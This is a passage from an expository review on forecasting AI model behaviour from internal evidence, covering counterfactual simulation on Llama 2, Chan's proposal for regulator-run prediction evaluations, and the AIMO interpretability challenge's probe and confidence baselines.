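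The computation required is one obstacle to using these methods on larger models. Huang and colleagues repeated the country task with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using inputs similar to those they had used to locate the variable. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the best confidence score. They did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation. Developers can repeat the checks whenever they update a model, but outsiders usually can't because they have no access to its activations. If a model continues to learn after release, the results apply to an earlier version.

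### Scoring forecasts of behaviour

Researchers can find out how much internal evidence helps by asking people to make forecasts with it. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post by Chan for the research organisation GovAI, proposes *prediction evaluations*. A developer first runs a set of tests on a model. An administrator, such as a regulator, prepares a different set and describes it to the developer, but prevents them from running it. The developer then predicts whether the model will succeed on each new test. The administrator records the predictions and compares them with the results.

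A developer whose predictions are little better than chance probably does not understand how the model's behaviour generalises, and Chan suggests that a regulator might then require more testing or closer monitoring. The standard could also be relative, requiring forecasters who know the model well to at least beat people who know only basic facts, such as its size and training computation. OpenAI's advance predictions for HumanEval and the forecasts for the biology trial were similar exercises, although they were not done to license a model.

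Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it, but if a regulator punishes only underestimates, developers will predict dangerous capabilities in every model. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind the forecasts, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. He acknowledges that it would be simpler to spend the effort on running more tests. If nobody can predict the results well, comparing developers will reveal little.

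The same procedure could measure what internal evidence adds. Two teams would receive the same test results, and one would also receive an analysis of the model's mechanisms. Suppose the model then succeeds on half of the new tasks. A team that gave every task an 80% chance of success, based on an old score of 80%, would have an average squared error of 0.34. A team that gave 90% to the tasks the model completed and 20% to the others would have an error of 0.025. If the two teams' errors were about the same, the analysis would have added nothing to the forecast, however well it explained the original results.

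*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest along these lines, using problems from mathematical olympiads. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved, along with access to the model's internals, and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. In a geometry problem, for example, the organisers can change the lengths of a triangle's sides and calculate the new answer automatically. They count a success as fragile if the model fails on most of the altered versions, and they leave out unclear cases. At least half of the problems are new, which reduces the chance that models have memorised the solutions.

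The organisers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. A linear probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a method based on the model's confidence as it worked through the problem was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error are wide, at about 8 and 10 points. Neither method uses a causal account of how the model solves the problem, so they set a baseline for methods that do. Štefánik and colleagues expect that the model's behaviour on the original problem usually won't be enough to predict the outcome, but they describe this as an assumption.
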